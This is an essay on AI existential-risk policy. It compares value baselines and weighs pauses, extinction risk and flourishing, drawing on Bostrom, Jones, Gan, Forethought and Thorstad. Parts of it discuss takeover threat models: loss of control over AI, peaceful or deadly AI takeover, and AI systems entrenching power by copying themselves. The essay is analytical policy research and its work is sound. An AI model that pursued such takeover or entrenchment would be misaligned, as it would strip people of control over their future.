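In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by settling space late. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If future technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and simulating a person takes 10¹⁷ per second, those stars could support 10³⁸ simulated people. Each century of delay then means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ fewer for each second. With only ten billion biological people per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

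Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than building advanced technology as fast as possible, even though these figures seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. In the running example, a ten-year delay would then lose about a hundred-millionth of the expected 8. Reducing extinction risk by one point would gain 0.1, more than a million times as much.

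This argument works only for delays that end. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, which raises expected value from 8 to 8.2. The gain disappears if the pause has more than about a 2.5% chance of becoming permanent and so leading to stagnation. People who care most about the distant future should therefore worry more about whether a pause will end than about how long it lasts.

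By contrast, the best policy for people now alive in Bostrom's 2026 models is usually to pause for months or a few years. *Astronomical Waste* anticipated this difference. It says that on a person-affecting view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from settling space, speed matters to them as well as safety.

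### What is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) compares an economy without AI with one that adopts it and immediately faces a one-time risk that everyone dies. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by a number, γ. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, the value of a year of life with consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c*, and death has a value of 0. A year at today's consumption is worth 6, and even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7. (Jones chose these numbers because Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year.) He discounts later years by 2% a year, half of it to allow for deaths. The totals are

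- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- with infinite consumption: 7/0.02 = 350.

Adopting AI is therefore a gain only if the risk is below 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the second total rises to 467 (7/0.015) and the threshold to 30.4%. Extra goods, such as cars, lose value as people get more of them, but extra years of life do not.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, half as many deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half as many deaths |
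|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the first row unappealing because it means accepting an enormous risk of extinction to gain wealth. In the other two rows, the running example's 20% risk is far too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also halves the death rate.

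The thresholds also depend on the baseline. Jones's economy without AI keeps growing, so it differs from the stagnation baseline. If we freeze consumption at today's level, the total without AI falls to 300 (6/0.02), and the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption rises from 7.1% to 14.3%.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the threshold. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the 7.1% falls to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more value. But the 30.4% rises to 91.2%, partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%. Neither calculation lets people adopt AI later, once it is safer, although Jones mentions this as a possible reason to wait. If people could wait,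 someone who cares about distant generations would have little reason to accept a 50% risk today.

Jones (2025) argues in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that if people value their lives as US government agencies assume, each would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing, so the case for much more safety research doesn't depend on the value of the distant future.

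### What a pause could buy

How much a pause reduces risk depends on what developers do during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

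A laboratory could instead spend the first months entirely on safety research and then follow the same development path later. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it needs only an eighth of that power for development instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan's central estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

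The 75% comes from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the research is only half as productive as Gan's central estimate, keeping the monthly risk below his chosen limit would require delaying development by more than a year, and a rival might catch up in that time.

Gan counts peaceful takeovers as catastrophes. If takeovers lead to extinction or the confined future in the running example's ratio of 20 to 64, Gan's policy cuts the risk of extinction from about 18% to 2%, and the risk of the confined future from 57% to 6%. Someone who compares the future with today counts only the lower risk of extinction as a catastrophe avoided, and so has less reason to accept two years without AI services.

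### Survival and flourishing

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly survival times flourishing (S × F). Survival is the probability that no event by 2100 guarantees a future of almost no value. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future.

In the running example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so expected value is 8. Ending all extinction risk would raise S to 100% and expected value to 10, a gain of 2. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise F to 100% and expected value to 80, a gain of 72, which is 36 times as large. This ratio depends heavily on the starting estimates. It is only 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%, but 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%.

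Which problem to work on first depends on its scale, how neglected it is and how tractable it is, meaning how much difference extra effort would make. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. For example, one country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for dividing up space require international agreement. With a ratio of 36 for scale, work on flourishing is between 3.6 times (36 × 10/100) and 360 times (36 × 100/10) as promising as work on survival. If flourishing were 10 times more neglected but 1,000 times less tractable, work on survival would be more promising.

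Forethought calls tractability the weakest part of its case and concludes only that work on improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves priority comparable to work on survival. Even that conclusion depends on guesses. The argument is a good one for researching what would improve those futures, but a weaker one for moving large sums away from work on survival.

The baselines that most people use help explain the neglect. If a life is valued at about $10 million, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk that everyone in the country dies. They may spend some of that money as they learn more about such dangers, but hardly anyone would pay to make sure that distant galaxies are put to good use.

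The kind of world that needs saving also affects the comparison. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. If we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world (0.38/0.40). Expected flourishing falls from 10% to 1.9%, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

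How much to discount a rescue for this reason depends on how strongly danger and bad government are correlated. Forethought gives a possible reason for the opposite effect. If a little computing power can produce great intelligence, AI is more dangerous, but a civilization that survives it could also achieve more. And the rescue is worth almost as much to the people it saves even if their descendants manage the galaxies badly.

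### Is preventing takeover about survival?

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) counts avoiding permanent disempowerment by valueless AI as part of survival. But Forethought formally defines a near-worthless future as one within 0.1 points of zero. The confined future is worth 5, so by that definition it counts as survival, and preventing it counts as work on flourishing.

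The ratio of 36 is not an argument against working on takeover. If extinction comes only through takeover, the futures without a takeover are worth 30 on average (4.8/0.16), so preventing every takeover would raise expected value from 8 to 30. That gain of 22 is eleven times the gain from ending extinction while leaving the odds among surviving futures unchanged, and 16 of the 22 points come from replacing the confined future.

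A participant in *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about these priorities, similarly said that reducing AI risk is almost entirely about improving the futures in which "we" survive. Forethought admits that its division puts some takeovers on each side, and says it could not find a better one.

One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* expects near-optimal flourishing if researchers solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and death for everyone if they don't. Work on survival and work on flourishing would then be nearly the same. This view seems too simple, because people could use perfectly obedient AI to build a dictatorship.

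Another objection is that flourishing can wait until humanity is safe. A reply on Forethought's newsletter calls this argument "generally overstated". The argument is certainly weak for decisions that people can't reverse later.

As others have pointed out, surviving this century achieves little unless the risk of extinction then stays low permanently. But a high risk in later centuries reduces the value of work on survival and work on flourishing equally, so it doesn't favour either. It does suggest a third priority, which is making institutions wise enough to keep the risk low.

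### Power that nobody can take back

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* criticises Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian rule that makes the whole future 5% worse. The rule favours this government, but if a surviving future is otherwise worth 100, the government would lower expected value from 99 to 95.

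The rule would make sense if nearly every future were either almost worthless or close to the best. Forethought doubts this, because different groups will probably divide resources and use them differently, which allows for every level of value in between. The first division of resources could also last. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of themselves and checking that their goals had not changed. Star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first could keep them. Even a dictatorship that would otherwise last only ten years could become permanent if its leaders acquired such AI in that time.

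Forethought therefore recommends spreading control of AI across countries and companies, requiring governments to renew major treaties, and delaying the allocation of space. Someone who compares the future with today can support spreading control for a different reason: concentrated power threatens votes and legal rights that people already have. The stagnation baseline gives less support for this, since a dictatorship with excellent medicine could still leave people better off than if nobody had built AI.

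Spreading power could fall short of the best feasible future. If only one group would use resources in the best way, giving everything to that group would be ideal. But nobody knows which group that is, and many would claim to be the right one.

### How long is the future?

Most of the case for putting the distant future first depends on the future being very long. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity can then expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is only four if *r* is 20%. Eliminating this century's risk would add one more century. Reducing it by one percentage point would be worth five years of human existence rather than ten million.

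Reducing the risk is therefore less valuable when the risk is higher, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. This remains true if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times as much as this century if the risk is 20% per century, but about 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2%.

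The main way to avoid this result is to suppose that the danger will soon pass. If humanity faces a 20% risk in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, wealth or the settlement of space would reduce the risk that much that soon. He sets aside the possibility that AI could do it by putting civilisation under the control of one powerful entity. This is a serious omission for AI, because permanent AI control might make humanity very safe, as in the confined future, while preventing most of what it could have achieved.

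*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a proposed $250 billion programme to reduce biological threats by 1%. One estimate put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Allowing for a total extinction risk of 20% per century raises this to between $7,100 and $20,000, while the best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. Thorstad also points out that the future population may be small. If women have an average of 1.66 children, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, compared with Sagan's 500 trillion. Digital minds could make the future population larger, because people could design them to multiply.

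Defenders of long-term priorities accept much of the arithmetic. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that even a 0.001% risk per thousand years leaves humanity less than a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years. But nobody can be sure the risk will stay constant. If humanity survives this century and then has just a 1% chance of a billion safe years, it can expect at least 100,000 more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds at least 1,000 centuries to humanity's expected future.

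*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk may be lower than critics assume. Suppose we think annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely. Humanity can expect to last 1,000 years under the first and 10,000 under the second. The average is 5,500 years, which is 5.5 times the pessimistic estimate and just over half the optimistic one. These replies show that the future could still dominate the calculation, but only through possibilities whose odds we can barely estimate.

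The force of Thorstad's objections depends on the baseline. They hardly weaken the case for protecting people alive today. With 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, however long humanity would have lasted. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worthwhile for the sake of present people alone. The objections also do not change Forethought's ratio of 36, because a shorter future reduces the value of work on survival and work on flourishing in the same proportion.

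But the best feasible future could be much smaller. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have only about a one in ten thousand chance of lasting another 41 centuries. The 99.99th percentile would then be a future of about 4,100 years, which is too short to reach other galaxies.

### Priorities side by side

The baselines differ most on harms that AI does to people now, such as fraud, accidents and lost jobs. Under the status quo baseline, a lost job counts as a loss. Under the stagnation baseline, it counts only if the worker would have kept the job without AI, and it is weighed against the benefits of AI. Compared with the best achievable future, which could span galaxies, one lost job is negligible, but mass unemployment could still matter if it weakened democracies before they had decided who would control AI.

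In the table, a dagger (†) marks an action that at least three baselines support. The first two rows count only people now alive, and the last two count everyone who might ever live.

| Baseline | Pausing | Preventing takeover | Sharing power and resources | Harms to people now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Pause while this lowers the risk of death† | Prevent deadly takeovers†, and peaceful ones that remove existing freedoms† | Protect the votes, rights and incomes people have; keep power spread out† | High priority |
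| Stagnation | Pause briefly, while safety is improving fast† | Prevent deadly takeovers†; a peaceful one may still be a gain | Give everyone access to better medicine | Count if people would have been better off without AI |
| Expected value | Pause for as long as this lowers the risk, if the pause will end† | Prevent deadly and peaceful takeovers† | Keep power spread out† | Count mainly if they change the long-term odds |
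| Best feasible future | Pause for as long as this lowers the risk, if the pause will end† | Prevent deadly and peaceful takeovers† | Keep power spread out†; delay dividing up space | Count mainly if they lead to permanent mistakes |
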